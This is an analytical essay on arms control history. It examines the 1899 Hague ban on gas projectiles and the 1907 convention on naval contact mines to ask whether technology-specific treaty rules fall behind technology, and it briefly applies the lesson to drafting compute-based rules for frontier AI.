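# Arms control treaties as evidence for governing AI: why bans on specific technologies fall behind

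## What kinds of rule can a treaty set for a technology?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states develop, build, keep or use. The best known are treaties, which are written agreements that bind states under international law. States have written them for particular weapons since 1868, when a conference at St Petersburg produced a declaration against small exploding projectiles. Later texts dealt with poison gas, naval mines, battleships, nuclear missiles and blinding lasers. Some of these rules held for decades, while others collapsed in the first serious war. Watts (2015) reviewed the record weapon by weapon in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* and found that apparently similar technologies had met quite different fates, and that no existing theory explained why.

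Engineers keep developing a technology after negotiators settle a treaty's wording, which is a difficulty for all of these agreements. A rule that exactly describes a dangerous device when the treaty is signed may describe an obsolete one twenty years later, while the device that replaced it does the same harm without fitting the description. It is less clear how much of the record this explains, since states may also have kept the weapons they found useful, whatever the treaty said.

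### Four kinds of rule

Treaty rules for a technology differ first in what they pick out.

- A *type-specific rule* applies to a device described by its design. In the St Petersburg declaration, the parties gave up explosive projectiles that weighed less than 400 grammes.
- A *purpose-based rule* covers anything that someone makes or holds for a forbidden purpose, whatever its design. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (the OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections), a state may use a toxic chemical in industry but may not hold the same chemical as a weapon. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion.
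- A *numerical limit* caps a measurable quantity. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, no party could build or acquire a capital ship, the largest class of warship, of more than 35,000 tons.
- A *rule of conduct* leaves the weapon alone and governs how armed forces may use it. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", which took in aircraft as well as guns.

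Real treaties mix these kinds of rule. The 400-gramme limit of 1868 is a number inside a description of a type of weapon, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers names both a device (a laser) and a purpose (permanent blinding). A weapon must meet both conditions before such a rule applies, so the rule covers fewer weapons than either condition would alone.

States write rules about specific designs, despite the risk that those designs will change, mainly because such rules are clear. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that restraint needs a line that every side can recognise, and that "no gas" works better than a complicated rule about when gas is acceptable. In their reading of the cases, states that had agreed to permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others tended to widen its use once a war began. They allow for exceptions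 such as the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had complicated rules and still worked for a time. But only two governments had to agree on those rules, which mostly applied in peacetime.

The general principles of the law of war, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, are at the opposite extreme from rules that describe a particular device. They apply to every weapon, including new ones, without states having to consent again. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, also requires its parties to review the legality of each new weapon they develop or acquire. But Watts finds the principles too vague to restrain much. His example is a change in the wording of the ban on unnecessary suffering. A declaration drafted at Brussels in 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that the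 designer must have intended the suffering. The English version of the Hague regulations of 1899 used "of a nature to cause" instead, which suggests that the effect is enough.

### Use, possession and development

Rules also differ in which stage of a weapon's life they cover. Scharre and Lamberth distinguish rules on access to the underlying technology, bans on developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon, caps on the number a state may hold, and rules on use in war. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access, while the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel landmines bans production and stockpiling.

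A treaty can ban the use of a weapon without restricting anything that comes before use. The 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* committed its parties only to abstain from using certain gas projectiles, so a party could design, manufacture and store them without breaching it. The first real test of such a promise comes in wartime, when the temptation to break it is greatest. A ban on possession tests compliance in peacetime, but someone then has to find out what the other side has stored.

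*Verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep a treaty, ranges from very intrusive to almost nonexistent. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any party that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise inspection, which the other has no right to refuse. The OPCW calls these challenge inspections. For several Cold War treaties, the American and Soviet governments relied on their own satellites and other national means. The Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provision, which Scharre and Lamberth suggest may be because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. One drawback of inspection is that an inspector who confirms that a weapon is legal may also learn its weaknesses.

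Negotiators sometimes word a treaty so that compliance can be checked. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, although the real worry was the nuclear warhead, because outsiders could observe a missile far more easily than they could establish what it carried. Negotiators in that position accept a rule that is too broad, and that may become outdated, because they can monitor it.

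### Dual-use technologies and pre-emptive rules

A technology is *dual-use* when it has both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and harmful ones. Lorries, for example, can carry food or troops. The usual worry is that a rule strict enough to stop the military use will stifle the civilian one, or that a rule that spares the civilian use will leave the weapon easy to obtain.

Scharre and Lamberth think this can be overstated. They point out that early attempts to restrain submarines and aircraft failed even though states had no trouble defining a submarine and did not need to limit civilian engines. They attribute the failures to the way those weapons operated in war. The argument is persuasive for rules about use but weaker for bans on possession. When the United States proposed abolishing all bombing aircraft in the early 1930s, some other governments worried that civil aircraft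 could be used for bombing instead.

A *pre-emptive rule*, which scholars also call "ex ante" regulation, is one that states agree before a weapon has been used, or used widely. The weapon is easier to give up at that stage because no army depends on it yet and no office within the ministry exists to defend it. But nobody knows how useful or terrible it will be, and governments hesitate to renounce something that might win a war. The drafters also have to describe something they have not seen. The parties to *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching of Projectiles* (ICRC text), also from 1899, dealt with that uncertainty by giving up attacks from balloons for only five years and extending the promise to "other new methods of a similar nature".

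### How a treaty comes to bind a state, and how it stops

States collected the general rules for making and ending treaties in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention entered into force in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, except where its rules already bound them independently, so older treaties have to be read according to their own clauses. The sequence it sets out is still a useful guide. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference takes a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. Representatives then sign it. Where a treaty provides for ratification, signature alone does not make a state a party, though a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a state gives other states its consent to be bound. The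 treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, and then binds only its parties.

These steps take time. The gas declaration is dated 29 July 1899 but entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The thirteen-month delay made little difference for artillery in 1899, but a similar delay could matter a good deal for a technology that changes within months.

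An *amendment* is an agreed change to a treaty's text. Under the United Nations convention, every party has the right to help decide on a proposed amendment, but the change binds only the parties that accept it. The old text still governs relations between those parties and the rest. An amendment can therefore leave two versions in force at once, and the state that most wants the new device has the most reason to stay with the old version. Interpretation can also adapt a treaty somewhat without changing its text. Readers must consider the treaty's object and purpose, and later practice that shows what the parties agree it means, but they must still respect the ordinary meaning of the words.

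*Withdrawal* is a party's exit from a treaty, which the gas declaration allowed on one year's notice. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party can also entitle the others to suspend the treaty. A fundamental change of circumstances can entitle a party to suspend the treaty or leave it, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A new technology might conceivably meet these conditions. The rule would then let a party out of the treaty, but it would not extend the treaty's terms to the new technology.

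### Three ways for a rule to fail

When a forbidden kind of harm happens anyway, people tend to say that the treaty failed. That can mean three quite different things.

The first is *lag*, which occurs when a technology changes and the rule's wording no longer covers what it was meant to restrain. A state can then cause the harm without breaking the rule as written. The standard example is Germany's release of gas from canisters in the First World War, which the 1899 text did not cover because it mentioned only projectiles.

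A *breach* is simpler. The words cover the act, the treaty binds the state, and the state does it regardless.

In the remaining case, *non-application*, the words cover the act but the treaty does not legally govern it. The state may never have ratified the treaty or may have left it, or the treaty's own terms may stop it from applying. The St Petersburg declaration applied only to wars between its parties, all of them European states, so colonial wars fell outside it. The ICRC's gas declaration had the same limit. Both texts also contained a *general participation clause*, under which the declaration ceased to bind in a war between its parties as soon as a state outside it joined one of the sides, so one small ally could release every party in a large coalition war.

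Each failure calls for a different remedy. Better drafting or quicker amendment addresses lag but does nothing about a government that is willing to break its word. Verification and the fear of retaliation address breach, while wider membership and fewer escape clauses address non-application. A tally of treaties that "worked" and "did not work" does not show which failure occurred. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, count an agreement as successful when it restrains what states do. That is a sensible test of results, but it does not distinguish a badly worded rule from one that a state broke.

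The categories can also overlap, and most of the disagreement about the history concerns these overlaps. A government that has already decided to use a weapon will look for a loophole, because using one has milder consequences than openly breaching the treaty. A treaty may then seem to have fallen behind the technology when the government was unwilling to comply and used the wording as an excuse. Telling the two apart requires judging whether the state would have held back under tighter wording, and the documents are only sometimes enough to do that.

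### Why the history comes up for AI

Artificial intelligence raises the same drafting problem acutely. Scharre and Lamberth consider the militarisation of industrial technology around 1900, and the burst of treaty-making that accompanied it, the closest historical analogy to AI. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a technology with so many uses that a pledge of "no AI" would resemble a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They wrote in 2022, chiefly about military uses, but the problem also arises for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A treaty might set a numerical limit on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). But *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computation is needed to reach a given level of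 capability, can improve, so that the same number of FLOP can produce a stronger model. A rule for "frontier" models would keep up with such changes, because the term moves with the technology by definition, but it would give an inspector nothing fixed to measure.

### How much the cases can prove

States have tried to restrain only a few weapons before they were used in war, and most of these attempts differ in the weapon, the period and the number of parties all at once. With so few cases, the choice of examples can determine the conclusion. Someone who starts from the medieval papal bans on the crossbow, which rulers ignored, will think that weapons bans are futile, while someone who starts from blinding lasers will think that acting early works. A list of treaties also leaves out informal restraint. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of the American and Soviet decisions to hold back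 from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement.

A deeper problem with the existing treaties is that states choose which weapons to negotiate about, and they sign most readily when they do not much want the weapon. A form of wording can then look effective because states happened to use it for weapons of little military value. The laser protocol, for example, was pre-emptive, defined the banned weapons by their purpose, and required armies to give up little, since they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Any of these features might explain why it has held, and we cannot tell which from a single case.

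## What happened to the 1899 ban on gas projectiles?

Delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 banned gas shells. In the First World War, the German army released gas from cylinders instead. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war, and most of it came from shells, which the declaration did cover. People often cite the declaration as a ban that technology outran, but the use of cylinders explains less of its failure than that account suggests.

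### The wording and its limits

The 1899 declaration, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), commits the parties to abstain from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Almost every term narrows the ban. "Projectiles" covers shells and rifle grenades but not cylinders that release gas into the wind. "Sole object" leaves room for a shell that also scatters metal fragments, and Vec (2017) notes in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* that German interpreters often relied on this phrase. The declaration doesn't define "asphyxiating" or "deleterious". Lawyers disagreed about gases that irritate without killing, and the British jurist T. J. Lawrence thought "deleterious" vague.

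The promise also covered only use in wars among the parties, and the general participation clause ended it once an outsider joined in.

Several English versions of the ban omit the word "sole", which makes the ban seem broader than it was. The clause appears without the word in *The Two Hague Conferences*, a history of the meetings of 1899 and 1907, in Thomas Faith's entry on gas warfare in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and in Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*. *Asphyxiating Gases* (1915), in the New Zealand Times, reports that Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, also left it out when he denounced German gas attacks in the House of Lords in April 1915. But Hansard (1915), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that Harold Tennant, a junior minister in Kitchener's department, included "sole" when he gave the House of Commons the "actual terms" three weeks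 later.

### The debate of 1899

The ban began as a fallback. The Russian government had proposed to prohibit new explosives and any powder stronger than those in use, but other delegations objected, partly because small states relied on explosives for their defence. Captain Scheine, the Russian naval delegate, then suggested a ban on projectiles that spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary pointed out that all explosives give off gas that does some harm. Scheine replied that he meant only projectiles whose object was to spread such gas, not those that produced it incidentally. Lawyers later exploited this wording, but it was reasonable, since without it the ban might have covered ordinary artillery.

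Supporters of the ban compared using gas to poisoning drinking water. They expected gas shells to kill more civilians in a besieged city than ordinary shells would, and they thought asphyxiation was a crueller way to die than being shot.

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the proposal at every stage and had his reasons entered in the minutes. He argued that no gas shell was yet in practical use or had been adequately tested, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive in battle or would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. He added that critics had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, but armed forces now used both without scruple. He also saw no logic in protecting men from gas while permitting a midnight torpedo attack that would drown four or five hundred sailors. He concluded that delegates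 could "vote intelligently on the subject" once somebody had produced a working gas shell.

Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not convinced. He wrote in his diary that an army might use gas against a town full of women and children, whereas torpedoes struck only naval and military forces. That answers Mahan's comparison with torpedoes, but not his point about ignorance. The delegates were guessing, and they guessed wrong about how gas would first reach the battlefield. But Mahan's position rules out any ban until a weapon has been tried, and by then some army may depend on it.

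Six of the states in favour had made their support conditional on a unanimous vote, so the Dutch chairman of the commission appealed to Mahan to make it unanimous. Mahan refused on principle, and Britain then voted against the ban because the vote would not be unanimous. The delegations of the other twenty-four states signed. Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, which left the United States alone in opposition.

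### From tear gas to Ypres

French troops fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas in August 1914. The German army fired shells containing tear gas and other irritants at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle in October, and at Russian troops at Bolimów in January 1915. According to 1914-1918-online, none of these weapons had much effect. All of them were projectiles, so whether they breached the declaration depended on whether an irritant counted as deleterious and whether the projectile had any purpose besides spreading gas. Both armies were therefore already testing the limits of the declaration before anyone released gas from cylinders.

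On 22 April 1915, German soldiers directed by the chemist Fritz Haber released chlorine from more than 5,700 cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. The wind carried the cloud over British, Canadian, French and Algerian troops who were unprepared for it. The attack opened a gap in the Allied line, which the German army failed to exploit. British forces copied the method at Loos in September.

The known reasons for choosing cylinders were mostly military. The historian Simon Jones writes that Haber made his proposal after earlier attempts failed, and that the Germans believed the Allies lacked the chemical industry to reply in kind. Two senior German commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, overruled them. The role of the law is harder to establish. Vec follows the historian Isabel Hull, who found no documents that establish the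 motive. Haber told a parliamentary inquiry in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently reviewed the legal position himself and was sure his orders were lawful. If that is right, the narrow wording may have made the decision easier. But Haber had planned the gas programme himself and was defending it eight years later.

### Was the attack legal?

The simplest German defence was that a cylinder is not a projectile. Mattox calls this hair-splitting, and perhaps it was, but it is also the natural reading of the ban's wording.

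A semi-official defence in the Cologne Gazette, which New Zealand's Evening Post summarised in *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), took a different line. It argued that the Hague agreement was meant to prevent unnecessary cruelty, and that gas shells were cruel because they fell without warning on men who could not escape. It compared a drifting cloud of "stupefying gases" to flooding a trench, which it said Germany's opponents had done in Flanders without anyone protesting. The argument depended on the gas being mild, and it was not. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant-major whose diary Mattox quotes, had also thought the gas would only stupefy, until he watched men of his regiment choke to death.

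The British government also appealed to the purpose of the ban, but reached the opposite conclusion. On 18 May 1915 an MP named Denman asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas that did not come from a projectile. Tennant conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles, but said that spreading gas was obviously "the object of the prohibition rather than the means". He was probably right about what had worried the delegates in 1899, since a gas cloud can asphyxiate soldiers or drift over a town whether or not it came from a shell. His reading is weaker as law because it makes the drafters' word "projectiles" redundant.

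The Hague regulations on land warfare, agreed in 1899 and renewed in 1907, contain a separate article, 23(a), that forbids armies to "employ poison or poisoned weapons". Unlike the declaration on gas projectiles, it applies whatever the means of delivery and whether or not spreading poison is the weapon's only purpose. Before the First World War, most commentators illustrated the article with poisoned wells, food and rivers, but in 1905 the French professor Frantz Despagnet compared poisoning the air with gas to poisoning water. German jurists later insisted that gas was not a poison. In 1918 Antoine Pillet, who taught law at the Sorbonne, argued that the article covered only liquid and solid poisons, because states had regulated gas elsewhere. If Pillet was right, the declaration had weakened the law by giving lawyers a reason to exclude gas from a broader rule.

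Some German writers of the 1920s denied that the declaration was legally in force. But the list of parties in the New Zealand Times includes every state that was at war in April 1915. The list is not wholly reliable, since it dates Britain's signature to the original conference, where Britain had refused to sign. Mattox also writes that Japan never ratified, in which case the participation clause would have released every belligerent when Japan entered the war in August 1914. But the newspaper's list gives the date 6 October 1900 for Japan, and such a specific date is unlikely to be a mistake, so the declaration probably did bind Germany at Ypres. It cannot have bound anyone after April 1917, when the United States, which had never accepted it, joined the Allied side. The same German writers denied that the regulations of 1907 applied. Vec answers that the ban on poison had been customary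 law, which binds states without a treaty, long before it was written down.

German officials also justified their use of gas as a reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act in response to an enemy's unlawful act. According to Payne (2012), in *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*, they claimed that the French army had owned 30,000 gas shells when war broke out, and that French and British troops had fired gas projectiles in the days before Ypres. Vec reports that modern scholars reject this justification. Claiming reprisal also undercuts the argument about cylinders, because a state needs that defense only if its act would otherwise be illegal. The Allied governments gave the same justification for their own use of gas in 1918.

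Few governments treated the attack as a legal scandal at the time. Kitchener and Sir John French, the British commander in the field, accused Germany of breaking its Hague promises, but Vec could find no official French protest, and discussion in France turned to catching up with Germany. The main formal objection came from the ICRC, in February 1918.

### Did the loophole cause gas warfare?

Armies moved from cylinders towards gas shells, which depended less on the wind. According to 1914-1918-online, artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas in the war, and Watts cites an estimate of as many as 66 million gas shells. This suggests that the gap in the ban's wording was not decisive, because armies relying on it would have kept to cylinders.

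Those shells were projectiles by any definition, but German jurists defended them too, arguing that spreading gas was not their sole object because their main purpose was to render the enemy harmless. Every weapon has that purpose, so by this argument the declaration had never forbidden anything. More plausibly, the shells breached the ban until April 1917, when it ceased to apply. Until then, whichever side claimed to have come second excused its use of them as reprisal. The ban's failure to keep up with technology explains the cylinders at Ypres and Loos, but not most of the gas warfare.

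Tighter wording might still have stopped the first large attack and so prevented the later ones. A little evidence supports this. Falkenhayn may have checked the law, and the two commanders who objected would have had a stronger case under a ban on all gas.

The evidence seems stronger that the ban's wording shaped Germany's excuse for using gas more than its decision to use it. The German army had been firing irritant shells since October 1914. It also disregarded the ban on poison, which had no loophole for gas released from cylinders. A handbook that its general staff issued in 1902 taught that a state at war may use any means needed to achieve its aim. Falkenhayn later explained the decision by saying that ordinary weapons had often failed completely against trenches, and that an army in this position needed something better. Allied officers reasoned in much the same way once gas had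 appeared. Lieutenant General Sir Charles Ferguson, who commanded a British corps, called gas cowardly but argued that Britain had to copy it, because the side that killed or disabled more of the enemy would win the war. Better wording would have deprived Germany of an argument, but there was no inspector or court to enforce the ban, and the Allies responded by building the same weapon.

### From Versailles to Geneva

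The treaties that followed the war dropped the language of 1899. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from manufacturing or importing "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". This wording was no longer limited to projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, and it was broad enough to cover agents not yet invented. The treaties also banned production for the first time, though only in the defeated countries.

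Opinion still had not settled against gas. Its advocates repeated Mahan's argument that it might prove decisive and no crueller than other weapons, and they now had figures to cite. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on The Trench, a blog about chemical disarmament, gives the official British count as 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 died. That is 3.3 per cent, far below the death rate from bullets and shrapnel. Documents released much later showed that the statistics left out whole categories of victims. Even accurate figures would not have settled whether gas was crueller, since its opponents objected to how victims suffered and to the clouds that drifted over civilians.

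At the Washington naval conference, a subcommittee of experts reported on 6 January 1922 that states could not ban research into new gases or limit the manufacture of chemicals with growing peacetime uses. The only practicable rule, it said, was to forbid the use of gas against cities and other large groups of civilians and leave its use against enemy forces unlimited. On the same day Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, proposed a resolution that used the Versailles language and condemned any use of gas in war. The conference adopted it almost unchanged. The American government, which since 1907 had been alone in opposing the 1899 ban, had overruled its own experts to get a wider ban.

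The Washington treaty never came into force because its signatories did not ratify it, but its wording survived in later agreements. Five Central American states adopted its substance in a convention that took effect in November 1924. In May 1925, a League of Nations conference on the arms trade opened in Geneva with proposals covering only conventional weapons. According to The Trench, an American senator raised chemical warfare there. This led to the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, whose parties accepted the Washington prohibition and extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare".

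The protocol closed the gap that had let armies release gas from cylinders, but it created no system of verification or enforcement, as Schmidt (2017) points out in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*. The United States did not want to give up tear gas, which its police used against rioters, and ratified only in 1975. Other powers joined with reservations. Under France's, which was typical, the protocol bound France only towards other parties, and ceased to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. In practice this turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. It was still an improvement on the 1899 ban, under which everyone's obligations could end if a country outside the agreement joined the war. Under the French terms, only a violation could end France's obligations towards another party.

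The protocol did not restrict possession of chemical weapons, and states did not ban it until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In the early 1930s, British intelligence suggested that almost every country that had signed the protocol was working on offensive chemical weapons.

### Price's argument about the taboo

The political scientist Richard Price argues that the 1899 ban mattered even though it failed. As Watts presents his argument, the ban mattered because of its form. The delegates could have prohibited the use of gas against civilians alone, which would have implied that it was acceptable against soldiers. They chose something closer to an absolute ban on a class of weapon. Gas was therefore already considered different from other new weapons when it entered the war, and those who used it had to justify themselves.

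The Washington conference is the best evidence for this. The experts proposed the kind of limited ban that Price has in mind, and it would have made gas a normal weapon between armies. Root defeated the proposal by citing a prohibition that already existed on paper. He borrowed his text from the Treaty of Versailles, whose drafters had described the use of gas as "being prohibited", which made sense only because of the earlier Hague rules. Without those rules, he would have had to ask the conference for a new ban when its own experts thought one impractical.

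Price also points out that both sides refrained from chemical weapons for a considerable part of the war, and Watts thinks the declaration likely contributed to this. That is hard to accept without qualification, because the French army used tear gas almost at once and the German army within three months. Any restraint applied only to lethal gas and lasted until April 1915, and during those months the German army was still looking for a delivery method that worked.

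Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist whom Watts cites in reply, argues that the norms against these weapons have never been straightforward or uncontested. Conditions at the front partly support his view. By 1918, according to The Trench, soldiers regarded gas as one more nuisance alongside rats, rain and shelling, and senior commanders had left decisions about gas shells to officers in the field.

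Mattox suggests a simpler reason states have seldom used gas since. Gas depends on the weather, is dangerous to handle, and is less effective against good masks, so the great powers may have decided it was not worth the trouble.

Fear of retaliation explains the later cases at least as well as a taboo does. Watts repeats a count that only six of the twentieth century's hundreds of wars involved chemical weapons. Several of the known users, such as Spain in Morocco and Italy in Ethiopia, faced opponents who could not reply in kind. But Italy at first vehemently denied its attacks, which suggests that it felt the stigma. In the Second World War, Britain, France and Germany all pledged to observe the protocol, but none trusted the others to keep to it. Schmidt describes how Churchill told his chiefs of staff in July 1944 that he might ask them "to drench Germany with poison gas" if it became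 a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He was dissatisfied with his planners' earlier advice against using gas in retaliation for the German flying bombs. Churchill, at least, does not seem to have regarded the protocol as an obstacle.

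## What happened to the 1907 rules on naval mines?

The delegates who met at The Hague in 1907 knew much more about naval mines than their predecessors had known about gas shells, because the Russian and Japanese navies had just used mines in a war. That makes the mine rules a cleaner test of whether rules fall behind technology. The drafters described a familiar device accurately, and within about ten years engineers had built a mine that did the same job in a different way.

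### Mines in the Russo-Japanese War

Navies first used mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop for legal experts. Thousands of mines lay around Russia's eastern ports. Both fleets suffered heavily, and mines damaged merchant shipping during and after the war. China was neutral, but its delegate told the 1907 conference that mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians. *The Use of Submarine Mines and Torpedoes in Time of War* (1908) says the operations near Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in northern China, brought the subject before an international conference for the first time.

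Governments wanted to protect neutral trade. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907), they also wanted to preserve the principle that a navy must warn an enemy merchant ship before attacking it. Mines of that period exploded without warning, whether a warship or a fishing boat set them off.

The leading naval powers favoured a ban, especially on unanchored mines. Mines were cheap and could sink expensive ships, so these powers, with the largest fleets, had the most to lose. Emerging naval powers refused because they wanted mines for blockades and for slowing a pursuer, so the delegates settled on restrictions instead.

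### The terms of the convention

The parties to Hague Convention VIII admitted in its preamble that they could not yet forbid contact mines, and they presented their rules as a stopgap until better ones were possible. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library has the full text, *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). An "automatic" mine explodes without an operator's command, which makes it an early kind of autonomous weapon.

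Under Article 1, a navy may not lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. The one-hour limit was a compromise between the two camps. As Chatham House explains, it gave a fleeing warship time to escape behind its own mines but limited how long they endangered everyone else.

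Article 2 prohibits laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The gas ban also used the words "sole object", but the mine rule was even easier to evade because almost any port also serves warships or military cargo. France and Germany still considered the article too strict and entered reservations to it, according to the list of parties in Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907).

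Articles 3 to 5 cover what a navy must do after it has laid mines. It must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If it stops watching them, it must announce the danger zones, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit", which the navy judges for itself. Neutral states that mine their own coasts must warn shipowners in advance. After the war each party must remove its own mines and tell a former enemy where it anchored contact mines off that enemy's coast.

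Many navies did not yet own mines with the safety devices that Article 1 requires. Under Article 6 they promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, so in practice they could keep using the old mines. Turkey rejected even this promise, saying it could not commit to improvements "not yet universally known", and reserved the right to defend the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus by whatever means it judged necessary.

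Britain attached a different kind of declaration, stating that the convention's silence about an act did not stop the British government from contesting the act's legality. Nobody was arguing about magnetic mines at the time, but the declaration would later help anyone who wanted to apply the law to them.

Article 7 contains the general participation clause, so the convention governs a war only if every belligerent is a party.

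The drafters foresaw that their rules might become outdated. The convention was to last seven years and continue after that unless a party denounced it. The parties agreed to reconsider the question of contact mines six months before that term ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. The convention entered into force on 26 January 1910, so the review fell due in July 1916, in the middle of the First World War. The third conference never met. According to Chatham House, Hague VIII is still the only treaty on naval mines. A review clause is the obvious remedy for rules that fall behind technology, but this one failed because it depended on governments being willing to meet on a date set years in advance.

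### Contact mines and influence mines

A *contact mine* explodes when a ship touches it. The usual design floats below the surface on a cable, with horns that fire the charge when a hull strikes them. An *influence mine* has sensors that detect a ship's magnetic field, engine noise or the change in water pressure as it passes, so it can explode without contact. Many influence mines lie on the seabed. Some have a counter that keeps the mine from firing until a set number of ships have passed, so a minesweeper's crew can pass over one several times and wrongly conclude that the channel is clear.

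British forces laid magnetic mines off the Belgian coast in 1918, eleven years after the convention but too late in the war to have much effect. Germany made them famous in the autumn of 1939, when its ships and aircraft laid them in British coastal waters. Acoustic mines followed within a year or so, and pressure mines in 1944.

The new designs also changed which safeguards made sense. A drifting contact mine is dangerous because it can hit any ship anywhere, whereas a bottom mine stays in place on the seabed and may be able to select its target. But bottom mines are hard to sweep and remove, according to Chatham House, which makes the duty to clear them after a war much harder to fulfil.

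### Practice in the two world wars

Navies laid more than 200,000 mines in the First World War, by common estimates. A German ship mined the waters off Suffolk within hours of Britain's entry into the war. In November 1914 the British government declared the whole North Sea a military area, citing German minelaying. In 1918 the British and American navies laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. Nearly all the mines used in the war fired on contact, so navies could not have claimed that they were a new type outside the 1907 rules.

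In the Second World War the total exceeded half a million, and influence mines became common. The British government accused Germany of breaking the convention in November 1939 and began seizing German exports in reprisal. Britain maintained its complaint despite the arrival of magnetic mines, but British aircraft were dropping them too by the following spring. In 1945, in Operation Starvation, American bombers dropped about 12,000 influence mines in and around Japan's harbours and straits to cut off its shipping. The operation comes close to what Article 2 prohibits, but Japan also moved troops and military supplies by sea, which was enough to defeat a "sole object" test.

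The convention did not legally govern either world war, because some belligerents in each were not parties to it. Verdragenbank lists only about thirty states that ever became parties.

| War | Some belligerents outside the convention |
|---|---|
| First World War | Russia and Serbia (never joined); Turkey (signed but did not ratify) |
| Second World War | Poland and the Soviet Union (never joined); Italy (signed but did not ratify) |
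| Korean War | North and South Korea (never joined) |
| Iran–Iraq War | Iraq (never joined); Iran (signed but did not ratify) |
| Russia–Ukraine war | Russia and Ukraine (never joined) |

Specialists in naval law go further and conclude that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. That may be slightly too strong, since China and Japan were both parties when they went to war in 1937, and India and Pakistan both inherited the convention from British rule. But the conclusion holds for every major naval war. In the terms used for the gas declaration, this is non-application, and it would have made the convention ineffective even if mines had never changed.

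### Does the convention cover influence mines?

The words "contact mines" appear in the convention's title and in each of its rules on minelaying. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, concludes that on a strict interpretation the convention covers only contact mines. Chatham House takes the same view, citing the legal scholar Steven Haines. Truver (2014), in *An Act of War?*, disagrees. He accepts that in 1907 the rules mainly referred to contact mines, but writes that they "would also apply" to mines triggered by a ship's magnetic, acoustic or pressure signature.

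The strict reading seems right as a matter of treaty law. The drafters wrote "contact mines" when they could have written "mines", and readers can't ignore the word "contact". Without it, the meaning of the rules would also be unclear. Bottom mines are unanchored, so Article 1 would require them to become harmless within an hour, which would make them useless. The drafters were thinking of drifting mines and probably never intended that result.

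The American navy's legal handbook, which Truver summarises, avoids the problem by applying the one-hour rule to unanchored mines "not otherwise affixed or embedded on the bottom". Chatham House also suggests exempting mines that can recognise military targets from the requirement to switch off when they break loose. Both changes are sensible, but neither is in the treaty, and there is still no requirement for bottom mines, which are among the hardest to clear, to deactivate automatically.

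Even on the strict reading, the general principles of the law of war still apply to influence mines, including the duties to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. But Letts explains that the section of the 1977 additional protocol that protects civilians covers naval warfare only where it may affect people or property on land. He argues that much of the section also reflects customary law, which would extend those parts to ships.

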